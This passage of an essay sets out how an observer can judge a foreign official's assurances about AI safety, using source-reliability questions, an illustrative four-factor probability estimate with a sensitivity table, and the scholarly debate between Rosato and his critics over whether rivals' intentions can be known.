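Suppose an official at a foreign ministry of technology tells a visitor that a laboratory delayed a model in March after it failed a safety test. The visitor should find out whether the official saw the test results, attended the meeting about the delay or heard about it from a colleague. If her department wants a bigger budget for testing, she has a motive to exaggerate its influence. An engineer who confirms the story adds little if he heard it from her, but much more if the delay forced him to rewrite his own schedule that month.

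Her story also contains details that others could check, such as the month and the name of the model. Unchecked detail does not show that a story is true, since Curveball's false account of laboratories and the Soviet physicians' story of contaminated bone meal were both detailed. The visitor should ask what she would have said if there had been no delay. She would probably have said that the ministry takes testing seriously, which she might say in any case. She would have been less likely to invent a delay that the laboratory could deny. Her specific claim is therefore better evidence than the general one, even before anyone confirms it.

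### An estimate with four factors

An observer can combine the four ways in which an assurance can fail into one rough estimate. All the numbers here are illustrative.

Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that the speaker is sincere. If so, there is a 0.7 chance that the speaker is also well informed, then a 0.7 chance that nobody overrules the policy, and finally a 0.8 chance that the listener has understood it correctly. The assurance holds as a guide only if all four are true, and the chance of that is

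0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.31.

Each step looks fairly safe, but together they fail more than two-thirds of the time. The rival may still behave safely when the assurance fails, for reasons unrelated to it. If the chance of that is 30%, the overall chance of safe conduct is

0.31 + (0.69 × 0.30) = 0.52.

The assurance has raised the estimate from 30% to about 52%. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matters most.

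| Change | Chance that the assurance holds as a guide | Estimate of safe conduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 52% |
| The speaker is certainly sincere | 39% | 57% |
| The listener has certainly understood | 39% | 57% |
| The speaker is certainly well informed | 45% | 61% |
| Nobody will overrule the policy | 45% | 61% |
| The rival would otherwise be safe 10% of the time | 31% | 38% |
| The rival would otherwise be safe 60% of the time | 31% | 73% |

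The most important input is the chance that the rival would act safely anyway. Raising it from 30% to 60% adds about 21 points to the estimate, while raising the chance that the speaker is well informed from 70% to 100% adds only about 9. An observer with limited time should therefore study the rival's past conduct, interests and laws before studying the speaker.

The weakest of the four factors have the most room for improvement. A perfect lie detector would raise the estimate only from 52% to 57%. An ordinary impression of honesty, with a likelihood ratio of 1.15, would raise the chance of sincerity from 80% to about 82% and the final estimate by about half a percentage point. Learning that the speaker was in the room when the leaders decided could raise the estimate by many times that amount.

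A lie about safety usually means the rival has something to hide, but the calculation assumes that a rival whose envoy is lying is as likely to be safe as any other. If the chance of safe conduct after a lie is 5% instead of 30%, the estimate falls from 52% to 47%.

The estimate must also account for how often unsafe rivals give the same assurance. An assurance should raise the estimated chance that a rival is safe from 30% to 52% only if safe rivals are about two and a half times as likely as unsafe ones to give it. If 95% of safe rivals and 80% of unsafe ones would make a routine statement, hearing it should raise the estimate only to about 34%. An observer who reaches 52% after such a statement has overestimated the chance that the speaker is sincere, perhaps because the speaker made a good impression.

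### Can anyone know a rival's intentions?

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato thinks even careful estimates of this kind overstate what can be known. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) and a later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), he argues that great powers can rarely be confident that their rivals' intentions are benign. Intentions exist in the minds of a few people who have reasons to conceal them, so outsiders can seldom get direct evidence. Indirect evidence, such as speeches, treaties, arms purchases and forms of government, usually fits both benign and hostile intentions. Future intentions are even harder to know, because leaders and circumstances change.

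The secrecy around Putin and Saddam supports Rosato's argument. He also argues that Washington stayed uncertain of Soviet intentions under Gorbachev and kept competing even as the Cold War ended.

Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, two of his critics, reply that states do not need certainty. They argue that a rational government adjusts its confidence as evidence arrives, and that some acts are so much less attractive to a hostile state than to a benign one that they should change minds. Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) treats Gorbachev's concessions as signals of this kind. In his models, a state should cooperate once its trust in the other side passes a threshold set by what it stands to gain and lose.

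Suppose that a government would gain 4 units by cooperating with a safe rival and lose 6 by cooperating with an unsafe one. It should then cooperate if it is more than 60% confident that the rival is safe. In the four-factor estimate, learning that the speaker is well informed raises confidence from 52% to 61%, which would change the decision. If the government would instead lose 40 units by cooperating with an unsafe rival, the threshold would rise to about 91%, and none of the improvements in the table would raise confidence that far.

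Rosato and his critics disagree partly about the stakes. He is concerned with states that fear for their survival, and for them a one in ten chance of being wrong may be too high. His argument is weaker for small, reversible steps, because a government can take them with modest confidence and learn from the result.

Rosato's pessimism is also weaker for specific plans than for general intentions. Khrushchev could judge whether 15 missiles would leave Turkey by the spring without knowing whether the United States was a peaceful country. Assurances about AI safety can be of either kind. A promise to let outsiders test a particular model before its release on a given date is specific, like the one about Turkey. A promise to develop superintelligence responsibly depends on what people who may not yet be in office will want when the time comes, and Rosato's pessimism about that is hard to answer.
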